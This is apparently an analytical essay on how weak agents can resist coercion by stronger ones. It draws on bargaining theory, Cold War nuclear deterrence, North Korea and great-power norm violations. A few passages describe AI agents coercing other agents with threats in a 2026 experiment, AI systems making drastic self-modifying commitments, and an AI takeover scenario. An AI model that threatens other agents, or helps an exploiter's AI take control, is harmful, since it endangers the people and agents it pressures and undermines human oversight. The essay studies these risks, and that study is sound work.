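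Communication helped more than repetition did. In an experiment without repeated play, Cason and Mui (2007) found that leaders left both subjects alone in 7 percent of cases when the subjects could not communicate, and in 25 to 37 percent when they could exchange messages about their intentions. The messages were not binding, so purely selfish players should have ignored them. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), the same researchers found that the rate of successful joint resistance rose from 15 percent with more restricted messages to 58 percent with free conversation. The leaders in these experiments could not ban meetings, censor letters or plant informers, as rulers outside the laboratory can.

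## Refusing to give in to the stronger agent's threats

In 991 King Æthelred of England paid a Viking army £10,000 to leave his kingdom alone. According to the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, he paid £16,000 in 994, £24,000 in 1002, £36,000 in 1007 and £48,000 in 1012. Each payment helped make further raids worthwhile. The Danish king Sweyn conquered England in 1013 despite the payments.

The least demanding anti-coercion norm requires its members only to stop rewarding threats. Nobody has to raise an army or give up trade to enforce it. The norm works because an agent that expects to gain nothing from a threat has no reason to make one, however strong it is.

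The philosopher Derek Parfit described a policy of refusing to give in to threats in 1984. In his example, two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. If the slave visibly becomes someone who ignores all threats, the master can no longer gain by making them.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a less drastic policy in reply to Kokotajlo's worry about commitment races. In these races, agents hurry to bind themselves to demands. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 10 units, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer demands 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer averages slightly less than 5/6 × 6 = 5, so it gains nothing by asking for more than 5.

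| Proposer's demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83 percent | 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71 percent | 5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 56 percent | 5 | 0.6 |

A responder that refused every demand above 5 would also deter unfair demands, but it would get nothing whenever someone made one. A responder following Yudkowsky's rule usually gets something. It also responds to a demand for 6 the same way whether or not the proposer committed to it beforehand, so the proposer gains nothing by committing first.

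The idea grew out of a principle in Yudkowsky (2013), *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which suggested accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. If two agents could get 12 each by cooperating fully and 8 each without a deal, one of them might accept a bargain that gives it 10 and the other 11, but it should refuse one that gives it 9 and the other 14, because accepting would reward the other agent for demanding an unfair split.

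*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) applies the rule to threats that would hurt both sides if carried out. In one version of Chicken, a driver gains 5 if only the other swerves, each gets 2 from the fair outcome, and each loses 100 in a crash. A driver facing someone committed to going straight can swerve about 97 percent of the time, because the remaining 3 percent chance of a crash is enough to remove the other's expected gain over the fair outcome.

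Both cases follow from one formula. Let d be what the coercer gets if the target yields, w what it gets if the target refuses, and f its fair share. If the target yields with probability p, coercion does not pay when p × d + (1 − p) × w < f, which means

p < (f − w) / (d − w).

w is 0 in the division of 10 units and −100 in Chicken. The target has to know these payoffs at least roughly. Samin recommends that a target with no idea of them refuse.

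### Agents that do not follow the rule

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such games well, but he was less sure about the AI systems that people will actually build. In standard game theory, an agent makes the best response to what others do, which means giving in to anyone who has credibly committed to a threat. Developers might build this habit into a system, or the system might pick it up early in its development. It could then make binding commitments before it was wise enough to see that they were mistakes. *The Commitment Races problem* adds that AI systems may find drastic commitments easier to make than people do, because they can alter their own code.

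Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, doubted that the problem has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game, and Dai did not see how to turn this into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not resolve the underlying problem either.

A minority of agents that always yield can undo much of the rule's effect. Suppose 40 percent of targets accept any demand and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. A coercer that demands 9 from everyone averages 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6. To bring this below 5, the others would have to lower their acceptance rate from 56 percent to about a quarter. If more than 56 percent of targets always yield, demanding 9 averages more than 5 even if all the others always refuse.

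The coercer may also refuse to adapt. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that the rule deters only coercers who adjust their demands to the target's policy. A target commits to a policy without waiting to see what the coercer does, because waiting would let the coercer exploit it. A coercer can commit to a high demand for the same reason, and if both commit, they are back in a game of Chicken. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones.

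Kokotajlo was also fairly optimistic. Evolution and culture have given people many defenses against exploitation, and AI systems may inherit some of them. A bully in a population of stubborn agents wastes resources on fights and may provoke the others to gang up on it. Dai replied that people are often bad at resisting threats, and that AI systems that learn from people might be no better.

In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an AI agent used threats and punishments to pressure a second agent to approve something the second agent was assessing. When the second agent was threatened but still rejected the request, it named the coercion in 80 percent of cases and said in 77 percent that the threat had no bearing on its assessment. No agent that approved gave the threats as its reason. These early results are encouraging, but a language model's stated reasons may not be its real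 ones, and the percentages cover only agents that rejected the request. Developers can also instruct a model to behave differently. One prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tells the model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to ineffective ones, which is roughly how Kokotajlo's "cowards" behave.

### What the coercer can take by force

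In the division of 10 units, a refusal leaves the coercer with nothing. A stronger agent may be able to fight for what it wants. Suppose it can fight for all 10 units, wins with probability q and pays a cost k for fighting. It can then secure an average of

w = 10q − k

whatever the target refuses. Putting this into the formula shows how often the target can accept a demand for 6 without making coercion profitable, if the fair share is 5 and fighting costs 1.

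| Coercer's chance of winning (q) | What it gets by fighting (w) | How often the target can accept a demand for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot fight | 0 | Just under 83 percent |
| 0.5 | 4 | Just under 50 percent |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | Just under 33 percent |
| 0.6 | 5 | Never |
| 0.9 | 8 | Refusal cannot hold the coercer to 5 |

The target has to refuse more often as the coercer gets stronger. When the coercer's chance of winning, q, reaches 0.6, it can expect to get its fair share of 5 units by fighting, and above that no policy of refusal can limit it to 5. This threshold would rise to 0.8 if fighting reduced the coercer's payoff by 3 units instead of 1.

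Even at q = 0.9, the target can protect 1 of the 10 units by sometimes refusing. If the target also pays 1 to fight, war leaves it with an average of 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 and the coercer with 8. By not fighting, they save 2 units in costs, which they can divide. DiGiovanni describes a "mock fight", in which the sides skip the war and divide the prize according to their chances of winning it, here 9 to 1. A target that treats 9 as the coercer's fair share can discourage a demand for all 10 by refusing it slightly more than half the time.

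Some advocates of refusal would not call the coercer's demand a threat in this case. Parfit distinguished threats, which would be worse for both sides if carried out, from warnings, which would be worse only for the recipient. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning, and ignoring it would be foolish. A conqueror that would profit from invading is also giving a warning. This definition keeps the advice to ignore threats consistent, but the advice then fails to protect a weak agent when it most needs protection. The definition also encourages coercers to pretend that they would be happy to fight.

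Everything so far assumes that the coercer can seize whatever it wins. Suppose it can seize only 4 of the 10 units, and the other 6 depend on the target's skilled work or knowledge. With a 90 percent chance of winning, its expected gain from fighting is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6. The target can again hold it to about 5 by accepting a demand for 6 only about 70 percent of the time. Refusal therefore restrains a stronger agent only to the extent that it needs the target's compliance.

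The stronger agent can use what it gains from the coalition's compliance now to need less compliance later. In 1938 Czechoslovakia, under pressure from its own allies, gave Germany the Sudetenland, which contained most of its border fortifications. In March 1939 Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands almost without resistance. Dai raised a similar possibility for AI. Exploiters have had to keep their victims alive and reasonably content because they needed their labor, but a sufficiently advanced exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and let that system take over. Refusing such a demand matters far more than refusing a demand for money, and the coalition has to refuse while the stronger agent still cannot win easily. Kokotajlo accepted that power on Earth might become so unequal that bargaining would hardly matter.

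### Believing a commitment

A policy of refusal deters a coercer only if the coercer believes it will be followed. Early writers on AI often imagined that advanced systems would read one another's source code and see what each had committed to. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers this unlikely if such systems resemble today's neural networks, which may be as hard to interpret as human brains. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an agent may also change its code after another has inspected it.

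A more capable agent may be able to hide its intentions from a weaker one, which would struggle to hide its own. This could help a weak agent that will refuse to give in, because the stronger agent can see that it is serious, but it would hurt one that is bluffing. The stronger agent's promises would remain hard to trust.

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that agents may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Both sides must work to prove a complicated commitment, and the target of a threat does not want to help. A kidnapper, for example, cannot get a lawyer to draw up a contract that binds him to kill his hostages. A target may even refuse to look at the evidence. In the game of Chicken, a driver could put on a blindfold so that the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel.

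This argument offers little protection against a much stronger agent. Simple automatic devices can make a destructive threat credible without the target's help. The essay's example is Cold War systems that could trigger nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings. An agent that would profit from fighting needs no such device, because everyone can see that it has a reason to carry out its threats.

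Engineers have made more progress with ordinary contracts. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a checkpoint, the Airlock, that runs an AI agent's command only if a machine-checked proof shows that the command obeys the contract. In one example, the agent may book only an approved hotel, for up to three nights. Because the Airlock isolates the agent from everything else, the parties do not have to trust it. The method depends on that isolation, so it would not bind a powerful agent that can act outside the Airlock. Agents could also escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new identity, so a record of past conduct is useful only if they keep the same one, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

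### Honest disagreement about what is fair

An agent that demands 6 may sincerely believe that 6 is its fair share. If the other side believes in an equal split and follows Yudkowsky's rule, one deal in six fails even though neither side meant to coerce the other. The chance that ten such deals all succeed is only 16 percent. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes that knowing each other's payoffs does not solve the problem, because one agent's idea of fair cooperation may look like exploitation to the other.

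*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem with learning agents. In one of its games, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. An agent that wants the largest total prefers the first, and an agent that cares most about whoever gets least prefers the second. An agent that maximizes the product of the two payoffs would toss a coin between the options, because the average payoffs would then be 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, while either option alone has a product of 4.

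Agents trained separately on different principles tended to fail at games like this. Agents that could switch between principles cooperated significantly more, but an agent that readily adopts the other side's idea of fairness is easier to exploit. The researchers concluded that flexibility cannot remove this trade-off.

Agents of unequal strength may also disagree about what is fair, because the stronger one may think a division should reflect what each side could win. In the earlier example of Powell's bargaining model, war over 10 units was worth 5 to the side with a 60 percent chance of winning and 3 to the other. The stronger side might propose the mock-fight division of 6 and 4. A target that insists on 5 would have to refuse every time, and fighting would leave it with 3 on average, one less than it was offered. Members of a coalition would therefore have to agree on whether a fair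 division may take strength into account. If they decide that it may not, they may commit themselves to wars they would do better to avoid.

### The cost of refusing and the temptation to yield

At the end of Parfit's island story, the master demands a coconut, forgetting that the slave now ignores threats. The slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore a particular threat.

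Refusing hurts the target most when the coercer can do harm with little loss to itself. In Chicken, a 3 percent risk of a crash is enough to deter the coercer because it would suffer too. Suppose instead that a stronger agent demands 6, loses nothing if the target refuses, and can then inflict a loss of 50. The target still has to refuse about one time in six to deter the demand. If the stronger agent makes the demand anyway, the target averages 5/6 × 4 − 1/6 × 50 = −5, compared with 4 if it always yields.

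The refusals also have to be final. If a target accepted a demand for 9 half the time and otherwise settled for an equal split, the coercer would average 7. But as readers of Samin's essay pointed out, the other side may have honest reasons to come back with a better offer, such as new information about what the goods are worth. A target that cannot tell such an offer from a tactic will lose some good deals.

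A coercer with many potential victims can gain by making an example of one. Suppose it demands 3 units from each of ten weak agents, and carrying out the threat against one of them loses the coercer 4 units and the victim 8. If all ten would always refuse, the coercer does better to leave them alone. But attacking one is worthwhile if it frightens at least two of the others into paying, and the coercer receives 27 units if all nine pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threats between two parties also send signals to others, and that these effects can work in both directions. A refusal protects the other nine by making coercion look unprofitable, but the refuser alone loses 8 units when it could have paid 3.

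The group could penalize members who give in to threats. Italy did something like this in 1991, when it passed a law to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims' families so they could not pay ransoms. But the Italian state had authority over those families, which a coalition of equals would lack over its members. Enforcing such a rule would also make refusal more burdensome for the group.

Alternatively, the other members could compensate whoever refuses. The victim needs just over 5 units to prefer refusing, or about 0.56 from each of the other nine, who would otherwise each face a demand for 3. This works only if the coercer attacks few members at once and leaves the victim able to recover, which Athens did not do when it killed the men of Melos.

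## How the weak deter the strong by threatening unacceptable damage

Refusing to pay does not deter an agent that expects to profit from a war. To deter it, the target must be able to inflict unacceptable damage, which is harm that outweighs whatever the stronger agent would gain by attacking. The target may be able to do this even if it is certain to lose.

France built its nuclear strategy on this idea in the 1960s. President Charles de Gaulle wanted a force that could do the Soviet Union more harm than France was worth to Moscow, though he did not expect to defeat the Soviets. French strategists called this *dissuasion du faible au fort*, or deterrence of the strong by the weak. In *What Has Really Changed French Nuclear Doctrine*, Fried credits the idea to Pierre Gallois, an air force general. Another general, André Beaufre, worked mainly on escalation and the stability of deterrence.

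The argument relies on France being a limited prize. Suppose that everything the Soviet Union has is worth 100 to its leaders, and that control of France would add 4. A French force able to destroy 40 of the 100 would threaten ten times the value of the prize. The Soviet Union could destroy France completely in return, but it would still have lost far more than it gained.

### How much damage is enough

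Officials in France, Britain and the United States tried to say how much damage would deter the Soviet Union. *Unfit for purpose* (Pelopidas and Philippe, 2021) collects de Gaulle's statements on the subject. The British figures below come from *Unacceptable Damage* (2013), which the disarmament campaigner John Ainslie based largely on government files. The American figures come from *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a December 1964 memorandum by Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, and from the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on later planning.

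| Source of the standard | What the force had to destroy |
|---|---|
| British planners, 1959 | 40 cities, killing about 38 million people |
| British intelligence, 1962 | 20 cities, or perhaps only the five largest |
| De Gaulle, 1962–1963 | Between a quarter and half of the Russian population (30 to 60 million people) |
| McNamara, 1964 | A quarter of the population (55 million people) and over two-thirds of industry |
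| McNamara's department, later in the 1960s | 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry |
| British officials, 1978 | Command bunkers, or four cities including Moscow, or ten cities without it, or 30 separate targets |
| David Owen, British foreign secretary, late 1970s | One million people |

The highest of these death tolls is sixty times the lowest. Nobody could measure how much damage Soviet leaders would accept, so budgets and existing weapons shaped the answers. When the chairman of the British planning group proposed cutting the number of target cities from 40 to 10, the air force thought 10 too few and the Treasury wanted a low number to save money. Ministers settled on 15. Michael Quinlan, a senior defense official, later wrote that the planners had mostly assessed what a force could do and then considered whether that was enough.

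The American standard for unacceptable damage also took cost into account. McNamara's analysts estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of its industry. Another 100 would raise these figures to only 21 and 72 percent, because the first warheads would already have hit the largest cities.

A small force therefore does the most harm to an opponent that has concentrated what it values in a few places. According to McNamara's 1964 memorandum, in 1970 the ten largest Soviet cities would hold about 8 percent of the country's people and a quarter of its industrial capacity. The ten largest American cities would hold 25 percent of the people and a third of the industry. Ten warheads could have killed a much larger share of Americans than of Soviet citizens.

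The British five-city standard rested on a different argument. Losing Moscow and the next four cities might leave the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States, even though it would not destroy the country. Officials called this the Moscow criterion. By this reasoning, a weak agent can deter a strong one with less damage if the strong one has a powerful rival. An agent stronger than everyone else combined would have less to fear from such a loss.

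In 1972 the British redefined the Moscow criterion as the ability to penetrate the missile defenses the Soviet Union was building around its capital. They reasoned that the defenses showed what Soviet leaders valued most. As Ainslie recounts, from 1976 to 1982 Britain could be sure of inflicting the required damage on Moscow only when two of its missile submarines were at sea. When only one was at sea, it planned to attack five or ten undefended cities instead.

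### Counting the warheads that arrive

An attacker will try to destroy the weak state's weapons before it can use them. Of 100 warheads, suppose that 10 percent survive this first strike and that 80 percent of the survivors get through the attacker's defenses. The number that arrive is

100 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8.

If the weak state is sure to retaliate, deterrence holds when the expected damage from these eight warheads exceeds what the attacker would gain.

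| Warheads | Survive a first strike | Get through defenses | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percent | 80 percent | 8 |
| 200 | 10 percent | 80 percent | 16 |
| 100 | 2 percent | 80 percent | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 percent | 20 percent | 2 |
| 20 | 50 percent | 80 percent | 8 |

The size of the attacker's arsenal does not appear in this calculation. Ten times as many warheads help the attacker only if they leave fewer of its opponent's weapons in working order. A state with 20 well-hidden warheads can do as much damage after an attack as one with 100 exposed ones. (The same arithmetic would apply to other weapons, including the sabotage that some strategists want to threaten against a leading AI project.)

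Weak states should therefore spend more on making their weapons able to survive an attack than on building more of them. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compares US Minuteman missiles in underground silos with Polaris missiles on submarines. A thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million over ten years on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. But after a heavy Soviet attack, each thousand pounds that survived and worked would have cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris.

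Even when an average of eight warheads would arrive, there can also be a large risk that none do. If each of the 100 warheads had an independent 8 percent chance of arriving, the chance that none would arrive would be about 1 in 4,000. If all of them were instead on one submarine with a 10 percent chance of escaping detection, the average would still be eight, but the attacker would suffer no damage nine times out of ten.

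First strikes and missile defenses also strengthen each other, because defenses that look useless against a whole arsenal may work well against the warheads that survive a first strike. An attacker with 30 interceptors that fires three at each incoming warhead can engage only 10 warheads. Against 100, at least 90 arrive. If a first strike has already reduced the 100 to 10, the attacker can engage all of them, and if each interceptor hits half the time, slightly more than one warhead gets through on average.

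France's first nuclear force did badly on both survival and penetration. It relied on the Mirage IV bomber, which went on alert in 1964. Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that after its last refueling the aircraft would have been 1,350 miles from Moscow, with fuel for at most 860. Its bombs would have killed 40,000 to 130,000 people in each city. Even if each of the 36 front-line aircraft had reached a different city, they would have killed fewer than five million, far short of de Gaulle's 30 to 60 million. A 1959 air force note estimated that France would need at least 316 bombers to attack alone.

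The 18 land-based missiles that France added later were no safer. British intelligence concluded in 1972 that a Soviet attack would very probably destroy them all. Pelopidas and Philippe argue that France had no credible deterrent until at least 1974, when its third missile submarine had entered service. The Soviet Union did not attack France before then either, and the United States was committed to defending Western Europe throughout, so Soviet restraint is poor evidence that the French doctrine worked.

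### Why carry out a suicidal threat

Even if its weapons survive, the weak state may have no reason to carry out a threat that was worth making, as in Parfit's island story. A retaliatory strike cannot undo an attack, and it invites the attacker to destroy whatever remains. An attacker that wants to exploit this will hit the weapons and spare the cities, so that the victim still has a great deal to lose. The victim then does better to surrender, and an attacker that foresees this may not take the threat seriously.

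Quinlan objected to Owen's proposal that the ability to kill a million people would be enough to deter. Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'* quotes him doubting that Soviet leaders would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" for so modest a strike. He wanted a force that could do much more damage. A larger force does increase the harm an attacker would risk by defying the threat, but it gives the victim no better reason to commit suicide.

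Leaders may also be unwilling to kill so many people. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, the philosopher Anthony Kenny discusses people who reject any use of nuclear weapons but defend possessing them as a deterrent. That policy is a bluff, and it fails if the adversary finds out. The moral problem remains even when the population is not the target. According to *Distinction Without a Difference*, a British attack on Soviet leadership targets in the 1980s would have killed three to ten million civilians, compared with 13 million for an attack on the population.

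One answer is to delegate the decision, taking it away from a leader who might reconsider. President Dwight Eisenhower gave American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A North Korean law of 2022 goes further, calling for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system.

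Delegating the authority to fire makes it less useful to kill or intimidate the leader, but it allows more people to start a war by mistake. An officer may also refuse to fire. Delegation can only deter an adversary that knows about it. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) explains that the American arrangements stayed secret for many years. They were meant to keep a surprise attack from paralyzing the response.

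Schelling proposed another answer, the threat that leaves something to chance. A state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still put its forces on alert or send troops into a confrontation, knowing that events may get out of control. In the earlier example, the Soviet Union would gain 4 by conquering France and lose 40 in a nuclear war, so its leaders should back down if the risk of war exceeds 4/40, or 10 percent. Suppose France has 100 units and would lose 90 of them with its independence and all 100 in a nuclear war. It could reasonably accept a risk of up to 90 percent. The side with more at stake, relative to what it would lose in a war, can outlast the other.

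The danger has to be real for the threat to work. If five crises each carried a 10 percent risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be 41 percent. Neither side can measure the risk during a crisis, and a stronger agent that underestimates it will not back down in time.

De Gaulle's version of leaving something to chance depended on an ally. In 1963 he told one of his ministers that the French force was "the starter", meaning that if France fired first, the United States might have to join in. Pelopidas and Philippe think this describes the early French force better than independent deterrence does. A weak agent without a powerful ally can't use this plan, and the plan gives an ally good reason to distance itself.

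### Doubt in the attacker's mind

Gallois thought that France could deter an attacker without proving that it would retaliate, because the attacker could never be completely sure that it wouldn't. With the numbers above, a 10 percent chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the gain from conquest.

An attacker's doubts about each member of a coalition may also add up. Beaufre argued that several independent centers of nuclear decision would leave an attacker less certain how they would respond. If each of three states independently had a 4 percent chance of retaliating, none would deter the attacker alone, but the chance that at least one would retaliate would be 11.5 percent, just enough to deter it. This assumes that all three might retaliate for an attack on one of them.

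Attackers may treat a small chance of retaliation as no chance, so a force as weak as the Mirage IV may not have made France safe. Even Gallois did not think that any doubt at all was enough to deter an attack, since he insisted that the retaliatory weapons had to survive. Soviet officials seem to have seen the early French force mainly as leverage for France against its own allies. When President Georges Pompidou visited a Soviet missile command in 1970, Leonid Brezhnev apparently invited him to turn a launch key, then told him, "You have just destroyed France." Francis Perrin, the scientist who helped lead the French atomic program, had warned de Gaulle in 1959 that a few dozen hydrogen bombs could wipe out France, and he feared that a small arsenal would create a dangerous illusion of strength.

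### Whether the weapons can still survive

In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenged the assumption that a state can keep its nuclear weapons safe. They argued that technology had greatly improved counterforce attacks, which aim to disarm an opponent by destroying its nuclear weapons. States have mainly protected these weapons by hardening them, as in concrete silos, or by hiding them. In Lieber and Press's view, accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and better sensors have done the same to hiding.

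By a 2017 estimate, an American submarine-launched warhead had about an 80 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from 9 percent in 1985. If two such warheads attacked each silo and their chances of destroying it were independent, a state with 100 single-warhead missiles in silos could have expected to keep 83 of them in 1985 but only 4 in 2017.

Submarines are the hardest case for this thesis. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. But when only one is at sea, the deterrent it carries either survives whole or is lost entirely, so a breakthrough in detection would matter more to Britain than to the United States.

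States can also respond to an opponent's better weapons by protecting their own ability to retaliate. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that all nine nuclear-armed states prioritize keeping forces that could retaliate after an attack. By January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, about 20 more than a year earlier. It had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields and was building an early-warning system. Truck-mounted missiles, decoys and multiple warheads also make a disarming strike harder.

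*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes another reply, from optimists who think that even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. An attacker has to succeed almost perfectly the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. If it destroys 95 of 100 warheads and 80 percent of the rest get through, four still arrive.

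These replies work better for states with submarines or a large territory to hide weapons in than for a poor state with a few missiles. A vulnerable state may also decide that it has to fire before it loses its weapons. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the concern that small nuclear states have reason to strike early and on a massive scale. That may make their threats more believable, but a false alarm could start the war the threats were meant to prevent.

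### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest current example of a weak state trying to deter a much stronger one. It first tested a nuclear device in 2006. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 60 warheads in January 2026, with enough material for at least 90. Other estimates differ widely. Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* reports a South Korean researcher's estimate of 130 to 150.

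The number that can reach the United States is much smaller. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026), American military intelligence assessed in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and could have 50 by 2035. North Korea has tested mobile solid-fuel missiles, which are quicker to launch and harder to find. It has not yet shown that it can put several working warheads on one missile.

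If North Korea has ten such missiles with one warhead each, 20 percent survive a first strike, and half of those get through, one warhead arrives on average. If the missiles' chances are independent, there is a 35 percent chance that none arrives. An American president who attacked would therefore face a 65 percent chance of losing at least one city, which few gains would justify. With 50 missiles and the same percentages, five warheads would arrive on average, and the chance that none arrives would be about half a percent. Defenses may not improve these odds much. RBC-Ukraine's *North Korea's nuclear weapons could bypass*, summarizing a 2026 Bloomberg analysis, reports that North Korea's missiles could overwhelm American interceptors.

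North Korea can also hit South Korea and Japan with shorter-range missiles, of which it has many more. It deters the United States partly by endangering countries that the United States wants to protect. A weak agent can do this whenever the stronger one has friends or property within reach.

Nuclear weapons have probably made the United States more cautious about attacking North Korea, but a comparison with Iran, which had none when the United States went to war with it in 2026, cannot show how much. The United States has not attacked North Korea since the armistice of 1953, long before the North first tested a nuclear weapon. Even before that test, North Korean artillery could bombard Seoul, and China had promised to defend the country.

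North Korea's nuclear weapons have not ended its isolation. The United Nations Security Council has imposed sanctions and demanded that it disarm, and North Korea has refused. A deterrent that helps a weak state resist coercion also helps it break rules, because those who might punish it have to stop short of threatening its survival.

### Protecting others and punishing lesser violations

A norm against coercion requires agents to act when someone else is the victim, and nuclear threats are poorly suited to this. In the earlier example, France could accept a 90 percent risk of war to save itself. If the Soviet Union attacked a neighbor whose freedom was worth 2 to France, France could justify a risk of only 2 percent. If the Soviet Union valued the neighbor as much as it valued France, it would accept a risk of up to 10 percent, so France would back down first.

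De Gaulle wanted French nuclear weapons partly because he doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. The same doubt applies to a French promise to protect another country. A protector can make such a promise more believable by stationing troops in the threatened country, as the United States did in West Germany and South Korea. An attack would then kill the protector's soldiers and give it more reason to fight. In a coalition, each member would have to accept that danger on behalf of the others.

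Lesser violations present a similar problem. A state that would lose 5 of its 100 units by giving in to a demand should not accept more than a 5 percent risk of losing everything, and ordering a nuclear strike would be far riskier. Perrin told de Gaulle that atomic weapons could not help in secondary wars or even against outside pressure, citing Britain's experience at Suez in 1956. French doctrine later ruled out nuclear use in conflicts that did not threaten vital interests, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

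Even an attack on a nuclear state's territory may not trigger nuclear retaliation. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. Pakistan had about 170 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda report that both countries took steps to keep the fighting conventional. Pakistan's arsenal may have limited how far India was willing to go, but it did not prevent the strikes.

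## What happened when great powers broke international norms

In July 2016 the political scientist Graham Allison argued that no permanent member of the United Nations Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it thought infringed its sovereignty or security. China was about to lose such a case over the South China Sea. Great powers have seldom given up what they took by force, but most have suffered some consequence for taking it, and they have sometimes backed down in trade disputes. The broader conclusion some people draw, that norms bind only the weak, is therefore only partly right.

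| Violation | Norm at stake | Who responded | Main loss to the violator | Did it change course? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and France invade Egypt, 1956 | Against using force | United States, General Assembly | Access to emergency loans | Yes, within weeks |
| United States arms rebels in Nicaragua, 1980s | Against intervention | International Court of Justice, US Congress | A legal defeat | Only when Congress cut funds |
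| United States invades Iraq, 2003 | Against using force | France, Germany, Russia, Turkey | Allied money, a northern front | Not because of them |
| China claims most of the South China Sea | Law of the sea | Philippines, an arbitral tribunal | A closer US-Philippine alliance | Slightly |
| Russia invades Ukraine, 2022 | Against conquest | United States, Europe, Japan and others | Frozen reserves, lost gas sales | Only where it lost battles |
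| United States blocks online gambling from Antigua | Trade rules | Antigua | Nothing | No |
| United States raises tariffs on China, 2025 | Trade rules | China | Supplies of rare earths | Partly |
| United States threatens tariffs over Greenland, 2026 | Against coercion | Denmark, European Union | A brief fall in share prices | Yes, but it gained new base rights |

### Courts and the Security Council veto

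In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States, which was arming the contra rebels and had secretly mined Nicaraguan harbors. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled in *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986) that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed compensation. By then the United States had stopped taking part in the case and had withdrawn its general consent to be sued.

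A state that wins at the International Court of Justice can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Nicaragua asked twice in 1986, and each time eleven members voted in favor and the United States vetoed the resolution. In 1990, Nicaraguans elected a government friendlier to Washington. According to the court's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the new government dropped the case in September 1991, before the judges had set the amount of compensation.

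The UN Security Council cannot punish a permanent member, because that member can veto the penalty. Russia has used its veto to block condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine, and the United States can block any penalty for its 2026 war on Iran. Permanent members can also veto penalties against friendly states and any change to the veto rule. The UN's founders accepted this because they feared that trying to punish a great power would start another world war.

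States can still condemn a permanent member in the General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, but the Assembly cannot impose sanctions. In 1983 it voted 108 to 9 to deplore the American invasion of Grenada. President Ronald Reagan said the vote "didn't upset my breakfast at all".

The US Congress did more than the International Court of Justice to restrain the United States in Nicaragua. Senator Barry Goldwater, a conservative who supported the contras, was furious about the mining of Nicaragua's harbors and called it a violation of international law. Congress cut off military aid to the contras later in 1984, restored it in 1986 and refused to renew it in 1988. International norms may therefore have had some effect through domestic politics, although many members of Congress were mainly worried about a wider war or angry that the administration had not told them about the mining.

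Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, but they quickly gave way under pressure. They vetoed action in the Security Council, but the United States could hurt them without the Council. Britain was running short of dollars, and Washington blocked its request for a loan from the International Monetary Fund. Britain accepted a ceasefire the day after its paratroopers landed, and the last British and French troops left before Christmas. The Soviet Union had also threatened both countries, but the financial pressure was more immediate. The United States was much stronger than Britain and France, so Suez does not show that a weaker coalition could have done the same.

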